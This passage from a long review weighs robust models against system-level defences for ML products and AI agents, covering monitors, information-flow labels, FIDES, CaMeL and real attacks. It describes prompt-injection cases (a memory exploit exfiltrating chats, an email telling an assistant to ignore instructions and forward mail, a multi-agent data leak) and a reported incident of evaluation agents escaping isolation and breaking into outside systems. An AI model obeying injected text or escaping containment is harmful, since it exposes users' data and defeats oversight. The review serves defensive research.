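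Evtimov and colleagues also had a practical reason for leaving the model alone. Other software often relies on a model's outputs following a particular distribution, and a product that stores those outputs may have to run the old and new models side by side until enough new data has built up. Replacing a model in response to a new attack is therefore slow. The team found it quicker to keep the model and put separate defences in front of it that engineers could update immediately. But they admit that the methods they saw for rejecting invalid inputs were less robust than the models they protected.

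### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker has a lot to do before he can send a model a hostile input that works. He begins with reconnaissance, finding out what the product does with its inputs and getting some way to see its answers. He then prepares the input by testing versions of it on the target, on a stolen copy, or on a substitute model he has trained to give the same answers. Both steps come before what security engineers call exploitation, when he uses the input for its purpose.

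According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), academic attack papers usually start at exploitation and assume the attacker has already completed the earlier stages. A defence tested this way has to be almost perfect, because the owner has no chance to notice the attacker earlier. It also has to be part of the model. IBM's open-source library for testing AI security listed 31 defences against adversarial examples, all of which either filtered the model's inputs or tried to improve its answers on hostile ones.

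Their main example is an attack, published at a leading security conference in 2023, on software that detects improper access to hospital records. A doctor or nurse who wants to open a patient's record without a good reason makes other requests to keep the detector from flagging the access. The attack assumes that this person has full knowledge of the detector. Eykholt and colleagues ask how clinical staff would get hold of a model that the IT department presumably runs, and how they would hide their queries to it.

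The attack also needs a large part of the hospital's access log. With the whole log, it succeeded on 77 per cent of the target requests and 100 per cent of the covering ones. With partial knowledge, these figures fell to 70 and 25 per cent. Eykholt and colleagues define partial knowledge as 30 per cent of a week's log, or 24,749 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. One patient may account for several requests, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very wide. An accomplice in the IT department could supply the rest of the log, but he could also bypass the detector altogether, which would make an adversarial example unnecessary.

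The owner has a chance to interrupt the attack at each early stage, and Eykholt and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the probing is conspicuous. They concede that a robust model is necessary once the attacker has a working input ready. They also say that monitoring can only slow down an attacker who is actively probing the model, and that he could instead send innocent-looking queries, train a substitute model on the answers and prepare his attack in private. Such transfer attacks are the weak point of this argument for any product that has to give its answers to the public. The argument is much stronger for a hospital's access monitor, which doesn't have to.

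### What a robust model has to earn

*You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, which Edward Raff of the security company CrowdStrike published with Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris in October 2025, turns the question into a comparison of costs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Let $r$ be the cost of an error caused by an attack, divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is wrong on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. If an ordinary error costs 1, the expected costs per input are

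$$\text{ordinary model: } (1-p)(1-A) + rp$$

$$\text{robust model: } (1-p)(1-A+z) + rp(1-A+z)$$

Switching to the robust model adds $(1-p)z$ in ordinary errors and saves $rp(A-z)$ in successful attacks. The two are equal when

$$z = \frac{rpA}{1-p+rp}$$

A robust model is worth having if it gives up less accuracy than this. The table shows the limit for an ordinary model that is 95 per cent accurate.

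| Share of inputs that are attacks | $r = 1$ | $r = 10$ | $r = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |
| 10% | 9.5 points | 50 points | 87 points |

Raff and colleagues work through the case where $p$ is 1 per cent and $r$ is 1, in which a robust model may lose no more than 0.95 points of accuracy. Adversarial training loses much more than that on standard image benchmarks (7.9 points on average in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison), and they recommend that most companies do without it. They also say it is unrealistic to assume that attacked and ordinary errors cost the same. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court can make him, but a fraudster will have moved the money out of reach, so the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. At $r = 100$ the owner could give up 48 points of accuracy and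 still be better off, so the recommendation depends almost entirely on $r$. With the same share of attacks, a loss of 7.9 points is worth accepting once an attacked error costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

These assumptions favour the robust model. The robust models in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison withstood attack on only 53 per cent of images on average. If a robust model stops a share $q$ of attacks, the break-even cost ratio is $r = z(1-p)/(pq)$, or about 15 here instead of nine. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer but dissented from part of it, also wanted owners to weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attackers. In his example, which counts all errors equally, one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

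Both the 2023 preprint and the published version of the paper drop a factor $z$ from one term when simplifying the equation. As printed, equal costs would require $pA = 1$, which is true only if every input is an attack and the model never errs. The paper then uses the correct result, $z = pA$, so the error does not affect its recommendation.

A robust model also costs more to train. Raff and colleagues say that training one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, far above the factor of about eleven for ordinary ten-step adversarial training. The owner can spread this cost over every input the model handles, so even a large bill may not settle the choice. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, $r$ is 100, $p$ is 1 per cent and the accuracy loss is 8 points. The robust model then saves about 79 cents per input and recovers an extra $1 million in training costs after about 1.3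 million inputs. At $r = 1$ it loses money on every input, so it never recovers the extra training cost.

### Which attacks are worth worrying about

To estimate $p$ and the costs, Raff and colleagues consider three kinds of attack. Evasion uses adversarial examples, poisoning tampers with a model's training data, and inversion extracts the model or its training data. They combine each with three levels of attacker knowledge: white-box, black-box and grey-box, where the attacker knows some of the details. They sort the nine combinations into four classes.

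| Class | Meaning | Attacks in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The attack has a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model is an important defence | Black-box and grey-box evasion |
| Solvable | The attack is feasible, but other techniques deal with it effectively | Black-box and grey-box inversion |
| Unrealistic | The attack is unlikely to happen unless the owner is negligent | Black-box and grey-box poisoning |
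| Impractical | The attacker would need so much information that the attack isn't worth its cost | All white-box attacks |

Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical because anyone with the access they require has better options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Inversion is solvable mainly because an owner can use differential privacy, which adds randomness to the model's answers and provably limits what they reveal about any one person. For poisoning, the researchers propose that the owner attach a cryptographic signature to each training item together with its label. If an intruder later changes either, the signature no longer matches, and the owner can restore an earlier copy.

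The researchers based the classes on their own judgement of an average company. The classes also support the paper's thesis less than its title suggests, because they classify black-box and grey-box evasion, the attacks that robust models are meant to stop, as realistic. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attacks. But a 33 per cent success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The case for doing without a robust model therefore depends on whether other changes to the product can make evasion rare.

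### Designing the risk away

Raff and colleagues suggest several such changes. An owner can require a credit card or a security key before the model will answer, which makes getting access harder than fooling the model. Hand-written rules can restrict when a prediction counts. Retraining the model every few months can make an attacker's prepared inputs ineffective. The owner can also have experts check a random sample of predictions to estimate $p$. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that these measures mean extra work for the company or extra trouble for honest users.

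Raff and colleagues apply these ideas to eight documented cases. In one, fraudsters in China got past the facial recognition that a government tax system used to approve invoices. They used photographs of other people, animated with deepfake software to pass a test for a live face, and obtained $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues add that a modified phone fed the images directly into the app without using its camera, and that the app seems to have allowed unlimited attempts. Raff and colleagues would have people register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing invoices, so a thief with a photograph but no key could not sign one. A face-matching model that resisted small pixel changes would have made little difference, since it would still have matched the photographs to the people in them.

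Cylance, an antivirus product, is an exception. Its detector combined a model with a list of trusted software meant to prevent false alarms. Researchers extracted the list, copied text associated with trusted programs into malicious files, and got the detector to label those files harmless. Because the product runs on customers' computers, an attacker can study it indefinitely, and the company can't monitor queries or close the attacker's account. Raff and colleagues call robust machine learning one of the only viable remedies here.

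They recommend robust models more widely than their title implies. Besides products that put the model in the attacker's hands, they name companies whose data has already leaked, governments and their suppliers, banks and other high-reward targets, and successful suppliers of models that other companies build into their products. They advise even these organisations to list their models and the plausible attacks on each first, and then make models robust only where the risk is highest. The claim that most companies can manage without a robust model is plausible because most companies that use machine learning aren't on the list, although many of those that face determined attackers are.

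### Leaving a known flaw in place

The obvious objection is that this approach plans only for current attacks and leaves a known flaw that later attackers could exploit. Attackers determine $p$ in the cost comparison, so it can change. A lender that has never seen an attack may reasonably put $p$ near zero and choose the ordinary model. If someone then finds a kind of application that gets fraudulent loans approved, they will use it again, and others may copy them. A high $r$ makes this more likely, because the fraudster gains much of what the lender loses. With $r$ at 100 and an accuracy loss of 8 points, the robust model becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 1 in 1,100 inputs. Attacks could pass that rate long before the lender had a robust model ready.

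Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, and they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans. They reply that the balance changes over time and that an owner can watch it change. The owner is supposed to do this through random checks, but the checks need to be large. If experts check 1,000 predictions and find no attacks, the owner can be 95 per cent confident only that attacks make up less than about 0.3 per cent of inputs. That is more than three times the rate of 1 in 1,100 at which the lender should already have switched. To rule out that lower rate with the same confidence, the experts would have to check about 3,300 predictions, recognise every attack among them, and repeat the check regularly.

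A company also loses less by waiting than the objection assumes, because no robust model on the market would remove the flaw. The best one in the CIFAR-10 catalogue still fails on about one image in four under attack, so a company that adopts a robust model now would still be vulnerable, though less so, and would lose some accuracy on honest inputs. That is a good reason to wait if the system is a spam filter, because the owner soon hears about errors and each one does little damage. It is a much weaker reason for a lender that might discover the fraud only months later, when the borrowers stop paying.

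## The case for treating the model as an untrusted component

A lender that relies on its model without other safeguards is betting that attackers will rarely fool it. Many security engineers prefer not to take that risk, so they design the product as if an attacker could get any output from the model. This approach suits AI agents well because they read files, send messages and run commands through other software, which can block a request before it takes effect.

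### Guards and doors

The idea is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) deals with computers shared by many people, any of whom might be an intruder. It describes a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The simplest guard is a piece of hardware that stores where a program's memory begins and how long it is, and blocks the program from using any address outside that range. The check doesn't depend on the program's purpose, so it restricts a cleverly written hostile program as much as an honest one with bugs.

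Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. A secure system has to prevent every unauthorised use, and designers can hardly prove that they have thought of them all. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered eight principles that make flaws rarer and less serious. Under least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage when it goes wrong. Complete mediation means checking every access to every protected object. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing any access that has not been expressly permitted, because users soon complain about a mistaken refusal but may never notice a mistaken permission. The code that enforces these checks should be small enough for people to inspect line by line. Users should share as few components as possible, since any shared component may pass information between people the system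 is supposed to keep apart.

A reference monitor is a component that checks every requested action against a stated policy. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for those checks to be reliable, including the monitor, the policy and the underlying operating system. A program outside the trusted computing base cannot break the policy, however faulty or hostile it is.

An access check controls who gets information but not what they do with it afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over later use "putting strings on information" and knew of few systems that attempted it. One, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything a program read while creating a file, then gave the file the highest of those classifications. A program that read one secret document and 99 public ones therefore produced a secret file, even if it copied nothing from the secret one.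 This is an early form of information flow control, in which labels follow data through a system and determine where it may go. Such overcautious labeling also causes trouble in agents.

### The model outside the trusted base

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, applies these ideas to agents. It argues that designers must treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program, and enforce security in the system around it. The paper cites the long record of broken model defences and gives two reasons that don't depend on it. First, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so permission to act shouldn't depend on how a model interprets them. Second, an attacker's small change to the input can lead even a fully predictable model to take a prohibited action.

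The model is outside the trusted base, as are most of the tools it uses. The model could also attack the monitor, so the monitor has to handle any request the model might send. A better-behaved model makes the defender's job easier, but the security argument can't depend on the model behaving well.

The position covers what happens at the agent's action boundary, meaning the interfaces through which it reads files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. If the monitor blocks a prohibited action, no security violation has occurred, however hard the model tried to carry it out. The monitor should block the action whether it results from an attacker, an honest error or a bad goal inside the model. The position excludes false statements, flattery and deception by models, as well as questions of human extinction. It therefore offers little to the owner of a fake-image detector,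 which does harm by giving a wrong answer and takes no action that a monitor could check.

As evidence, they analyse eleven attacks on real products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code and the coding agent Devin, and list which of five principles each attack violated.

| Principle | What a violation looks like | Attacks, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | 11 |
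| Least privilege | The agent holds permissions its task doesn't need | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Some requests or inputs escape a proper check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted base | Outside content alters something the system relies on | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | The design depends on a person making the right decision | 2 |

One of the attacks used the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. When the app processed a document or web page containing the attacker's hidden instructions, it saved them to the user's memories. From then on, the app sent all the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

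The researchers find three violations. The app treated the memories as a trustworthy record of the user's preferences even though outside content could write to them, which violates tamper resistance. It could contact any server, even when the user's request did not call for it, which violates least privilege. And private text could travel from the memories to an unknown server, which violates secure information flow. Fixing any of these would have reduced the harm, even with a model that was just as easy to fool. If the app had rejected memories that came from outside documents, the attack would have ended with the conversation. If it had loaded images only from approved servers, the text would not have left by that route.

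The classification is loose in places. The researchers include least privilege in their discussion of the ChatGPT case but not in their table. Information flow is so broad that every attack in the table violates it, which makes it a poor guide to what an engineer should fix first. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the published work of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, so they aren't a representative sample of attacks on agents. It is also easier to say afterwards which principle would have stopped an attack than to build a product that follows all five. Still, the cases show that these products lacked ordinary protections, some of which their owners could have added without waiting for a better model.

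### An email assistant reads a hostile message

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft that enforces such policies. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks an assistant to summarise her emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Bob. Her colleague Carol has written to them both about the project. A stranger has also sent Alice an email telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the latest message in her mailbox, which is one of Carol's.

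The system labels every piece of data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. It marks Alice's request as trusted and the emails as untrusted, since an attacker could have written any of them. It infers who may read each email from the sender and recipients.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Carol's emails to Alice and Bob | No | Alice, Bob, Carol |
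| The stranger's email to Alice | No | Alice, the stranger |
| Text based on all of these | No | Alice |

The last row follows from two rules. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only someone who may read every part may read the whole:

$$\{\text{Alice, Bob, Carol}\} \cap \{\text{Alice, stranger}\} = \{\text{Alice}\}$$

In an ordinary agent, all this text goes to the model. Suppose the stranger's message causes the model to request that the mail program forward Carol's email to him. The monitor checks whether untrusted text could have influenced the request, rather than looking for suspicious wording, and blocks it because the model made it after it had processed the emails. The monitor also checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the message. The stranger isn't allowed to read Carol's email, so this second check alone would stop the request, even though the attack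 worked on the model.

Unfortunately, the first check also stops the assistant from doing what Alice asked. Once the model has read the emails, the monitor will refuse anything important it tries to do, including sending Bob his summary. FIDES gets round this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. That model sees only a name that stands for the stored emails, much as a program refers to a variable without displaying its contents. The work then takes three steps:

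1. The planning model asks the mail program for the emails, and FIDES stores them under a name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes a summary, which FIDES also stores under a name.
3. The planning model asks the mail program to send the named summary to Bob.

The planning model has read only Alice's request, so its decision to send a message and its choice of recipient are trusted. The policy allows the message body to be untrusted. The stranger can still fool the second model, but that model can't send anything. The worst he can do is spoil the summary, perhaps by making it blank or false, and Bob may believe it. An owner could require the message body to be trusted too, but then the assistant couldn't summarise anybody's email.

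The check on readers raises another difficulty. Because the summary draws on the stranger's email, the strict rule allows only Alice to read the summary, and the monitor would refuse to send it to Bob. To avoid this, Costa and colleagues propose enforcing only the first check. If trusted instructions alone led to a disclosure, the system assumes that the user intended it.

For some tasks, the planning model needs information from the emails. Alice might ask the assistant to create a calendar entry if anyone has proposed a meeting. The system can then limit the second model to answering yes or no. The stranger may cause a false yes, but he can't fit a new instruction into a single bit. A second query then extracts the date and names and passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

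### What FIDES stops and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and, by the team's count, none against the full system. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against the full system, but the team read the records and discounted them. It excluded cases in which the monitor had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack had only altered some text. Users might still object to the altered text, which FIDES's guarantees don't cover.

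The team used one fixed form of attack, so a perfect score would mean very little for a defence that relies on training. It would mean more for FIDES, which refuses requests on the basis of their labels, so different wording gains the attacker nothing. An attacker would have to find data with the wrong label or an action the monitor doesn't check. The test is weaker evidence about those routes, because the team labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and the owner of a real product has no such list of attacks to work from.

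The cost in completed tasks was high.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50 per cent of tasks, 8 points more than an ordinary agent under the same checks but 34 points fewer than one with no protection. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A better model, OpenAI's o1 (a reasoning model), doubled FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks to 16 points and raised its completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent. Both models are now old, so current ones may do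 better still.

A better model won't recover all the lost tasks, because FIDES blocks some of them by design. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An agent that does this for a legitimate file will also do it for a malicious one, unless something other than the text shows which file it can trust.

### A plan that hostile text cannot change

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value came from, and checks the security policy before every tool call. A second model, which has no tools, handles the untrusted text. That text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps to the program.

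In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested whether this protection holds when several agents work together. They built a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications, and ran each under CaMeL with GPT-5.2. They left out CaMeL's optional data policies and tested only whether hostile text could change the plan. The task was to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants, and the researchers hid in the database an instruction to email the same information to an outside address.

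The coordinator and the database agent followed the same plans as they would have without the attack. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the hostile text as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Each agent had worked as designed, but the text lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to another.

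Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo they adapted for groups of agents, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL independently, and none with the separate channels. An attacker who knows about the flaw can target it, so it can be more serious than the benchmark figures suggest. The fix also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest of the five models they tried.

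### Secure compared with what

Defining security for an agent like this is harder than it looks. The strictest traditional definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depend on the user's private data. But an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, so it would fail that test even if nobody attacked it.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary twin. The twin follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. For an agent $X$, let $D(X)$ be the pairs of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart by giving the agent the same input in both cases and comparing what he observes. The real agent $O$ is secure relative to its twin $V$ if

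$$D(O) \subseteq D(V)$$

The real agent counts as secure only if each of its leaks also exists in the twin. Suppose an attacker emails the meeting assistant an instruction to send its user's calendar, and the assistant complies. The attacker could have learned the same information with a genuine meeting request, so the assistant still counts as secure. If the email also gets the assistant to reveal a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because no meeting request would make the twin reveal that code.

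Dongol proves that one simple defence meets this standard. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use. This works however readily the model follows injected instructions, provided that each injection causes a single action and that the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough, because the model may obey before then.

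The definition also shows a weakness in human approval. If Alice approves sending a message and the system lets that approval cover any next message, an injected instruction can use it to send private data. The system has to apply her approval only to the exact text she saw. Even then, an attacker who observes when the assistant sends messages may learn whether a secret matches that text.

Dongol used proof-checking software to verify the theory and the verdicts on 25 small example agents. A proof about one of these simplified agents applies to a real product only if the product meets the same assumptions, including that the model can reach tools only through the monitor. The definition also ignores usefulness, so a monitor that refuses everything passes. It can understate a leak, too. If the twin lets an outsider guess a secret and tells him whether he is right, then an injection that reveals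 the whole secret adds nothing under this definition, because for any two possible secrets, some guess tells them apart.

The definition doesn't cover damage that reveals no information, such as an injected instruction to delete files. It also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, like the ordinary agent in the FIDES tests, because they have no fixed plan for a twin to follow.

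### Who writes the policy

A monitor's effectiveness depends on its policy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its list of exceptions mistakenly included one common network command. An attacker could inject an instruction that used this command to send passwords and keys off the developer's machine without approval.

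Developers can write a phone app's list of permissions once because the app does roughly the same things every day, but an agent's task changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the developer next asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, but by then the agent's memory may contain text that strangers wrote on the page. The agent could safely clear its memory, but it would lose useful context.

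Many policies also contain words that a monitor can't interpret. "Do not share sensitive data" is clear enough to an employee, but somebody has to tell the monitor which data is sensitive, and the answer may depend on the situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for software that translates ordinary language into formal rules, and for a way to check that both versions permit the same actions. The paper acknowledges that no such check can be certain, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

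The obvious translator is another language model, but using one would put a model back in the trusted base. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a learned monitor refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1 per cent, just as a spammer can keep sending the one message that a filter misses.

The objection is less serious if the translator never receives untrusted text. CaMeL's planning model has great control over what happens, but its only input is the user's request, so an attacker has no direct way to send it hostile text. It has to be accurate on honest requests, and current models are much better at that than at resisting attack. Its mistakes can still do harm, but the attacker can't choose them. This protection weakens whenever the policy has to change during a task because of something the agent has read, and designers haven't settled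 how to handle such changes. Villa and colleagues contrast Progent, which lets users update the policy as they make requests, with Conseca, which assigns the work to a more structured pair of agents.

### Labels that spread to everything

Labels work best when software can tell which inputs affected which outputs. A language model mixes everything it reads, so a cautious system has to assume that every input affected every word of the answer. After a few steps, nearly all the data carries nearly every restriction. That is why the ordinary agent in the FIDES tests failed at so many banking tasks once the policy checks were on.

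FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the planning model, but the planner must still see any data it needs to choose an action. The position paper suggests more precise labels. A system might estimate how much each input contributed to an answer, remove an input to see whether the model's action changes, or trace each input's influence inside the model. These methods could restore many useful actions, but the labels would then depend on measurements of the model's behaviour. An attacker might learn to influence the model without affecting those measurements, so the labels would lose some of the reliability that made them attractive.

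The traditional answer is to allow exceptions. An owner can authorise the release of a particular secret, or let the agent trust a particular document for a particular purpose. A digital signature proves who signed the document, but not that its contents are safe. Somebody still has to decide which exceptions to allow, and if the system asks too often, people may start approving requests without reading them.

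### When the agent looks for the way out

So far the monitor has had to stop an outside attacker who works by tricking the model. A capable agent might search for flaws in the monitor itself, and some critics expect it would eventually find one. The position paper takes this objection seriously, partly because of an incident in July 2026.

OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluations with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. The agents bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. No outside attacker was directing them, and they were still pursuing their evaluation tasks.

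The researchers reply that the surrounding system had not fully applied the principles. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections to the internet, but a shared service could make outside requests for them, so mediation was incomplete. The same service let supposedly separate runs exchange information. The agents could also use access meant for fetching software to reach much more of the internet than they needed, which violated least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about such shared components in 1975.

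This explains how the agents got out, and it fairly answers the claim that the incident proves containment impossible. It is less convincing as a defence of containment in practice, because almost any escape will look afterwards like a failure to apply some principle fully. A better test is whether engineers can apply the principles to a large product well enough that its agents can't find the remaining gaps. The researchers admit that this is difficult, especially when isolation depends on large general-purpose services rather than the small guard that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

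When something goes wrong under an explicit policy, engineers can find the rule that allowed the action and remove the permission. As long as the monitor works correctly, that change won't permit anything the old policy refused. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since it may fix one behaviour and disturb another. But engineers who close one route still don't know how many remain, and a more capable agent may find the next one sooner. The July incident is also unusually direct evidence about relying on the surrounding system, because OpenAI had switched off some of the protection inside the models and so depended more than usual on the isolation, which failed.

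## Where the views part, and whether attackers exploit the model

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that models are easy to fool and that a product needs some protection besides its model. They disagree about how attackers behave, what other software can check, whether several weak safeguards make a strong one, and who is worse off when a model is less accurate.

### Four points of disagreement

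Robustness researchers assume an attacker who looks for the worst input the rules permit. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a vandal would sooner knock a stop sign over than alter it to fool a model. If attackers usually bypass the model's flaw, making the model robust fixes something that did the owner little harm. Robustness researchers can answer that attackers change their methods and that designers should prepare for the worst ones. Evidence about real attacks can settle part of this argument, but it can't show what attackers will do in the future.

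Whether anything outside the model can check its answer depends on what the model produces. A monitor can check an agent's requests against a rule, even if somebody has fooled the model. There is no such rule for checking a spam or malware verdict. If an engineer could write a rule that identified spam exactly, the company wouldn't need the model. Other software can add evidence, such as the sender's record, or limit the damage by opening an attachment on an isolated machine, but it can't establish that the verdict was right.

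People also disagree about how much protection imperfect safeguards provide when combined. The software developer Simon Willison calls a filter that catches 99 per cent of prompt injections "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs to succeed only once. He was commenting on a post in which Google said it expected no single defence to solve the problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise describes prompt injection as something a company has to keep working on. Both positions allow for several safeguards. How much an imperfect one helps depends on how often the attacker can try and whether an input that gets past one safeguard also tends to get past the next.

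The last disagreement is about who is harmed by a less accurate model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* adds together the losses from ordinary errors and successful attacks as if the owner bore them all, but they often fall on other people. If a mail service handles a million honest messages a day, each percentage point of accuracy it gives up on them puts 10,000 more in the wrong folder, and the senders and recipients bear most of that loss. If the service keeps the more accurate but fragile model, the losses fall on people who are fooled by the scams that get through. An owner who counts only its own losses may therefore give robustness too much or too little weight.

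### Spam on Facebook

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the most detailed evidence on what attackers do. Six researchers from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton wrote the paper, which was published at a conference in 2023. The idea came from a seminar in July 2022 where people from industry kept saying that real attackers guess, Apruzzese and colleagues later recalled in a talk.

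One of their three case studies describes how Facebook handles spam. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. Facebook has four layers of defence:

- The automation layer looks for programs acting in place of people, which makes it hard to send a classifier thousands of test inputs in a short time.
- The access layer checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, in order to catch fake and stolen accounts.
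- The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as acting too fast or contacting people in an unusual pattern.
- The application layer examines the content itself, using the sort of deep network that academic papers usually attack.

A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer caught him. Facebook may ban him, remove the post, ask him to prove he is human, or do nothing for a while. The same post may get different responses at different times. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious at one layer may face a lower posting limit at another.

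This is a good reason to doubt research that assumes the attacker can query a single classifier without limit and get a clear answer each time. But although the case study describes the obstacles in detail, it has little on how attackers get past them, and no figures for how many spammers each layer stops or for what the successful ones did.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The phishing case study does have data on attackers. A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or another company to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for records from its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare how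 pages look and find login forms.

The researchers restricted the search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers checked these pages by eye for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after looking at about 4,600. The pages they discarded were simply unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

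| What the phishers did | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped images | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Overlaid or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Put patterns in the background | 8 |
| Disguised words such as "log in" | 6 |
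| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used many of these tricks for decades to confuse software that reads text in pictures, and none requires a gradient. The researchers concluded that gradient methods were unlikely to have produced the pages, but a finished page doesn't show how someone made it. In the 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

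The pages are still adversarial examples in the broad sense, since the phishers apparently chose them to make software err. They attacked the detector's classifiers, or the text-reading software that works with them, rather than bypassing the detector, and had some success. The study is therefore evidence against the assumption that attackers make tiny, calculated changes, but much weaker evidence against the value of robust models in general. A classifier that could still recognise a blurred or stretched logo would have helped this company. That ability is a kind of model robustness, although the standard image benchmarks don't measure it.

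### Four ways to a perfect score

The third case study is a 2021 contest in which companies invited people to evade phishing detectors. Each team received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page looked the same in a browser but got a phishing probability below 0.1 from seven detectors. Teams couldn't see inside the detectors, but they could submit as many pages as they liked and see the scores. The organisers broke ties by counting queries.

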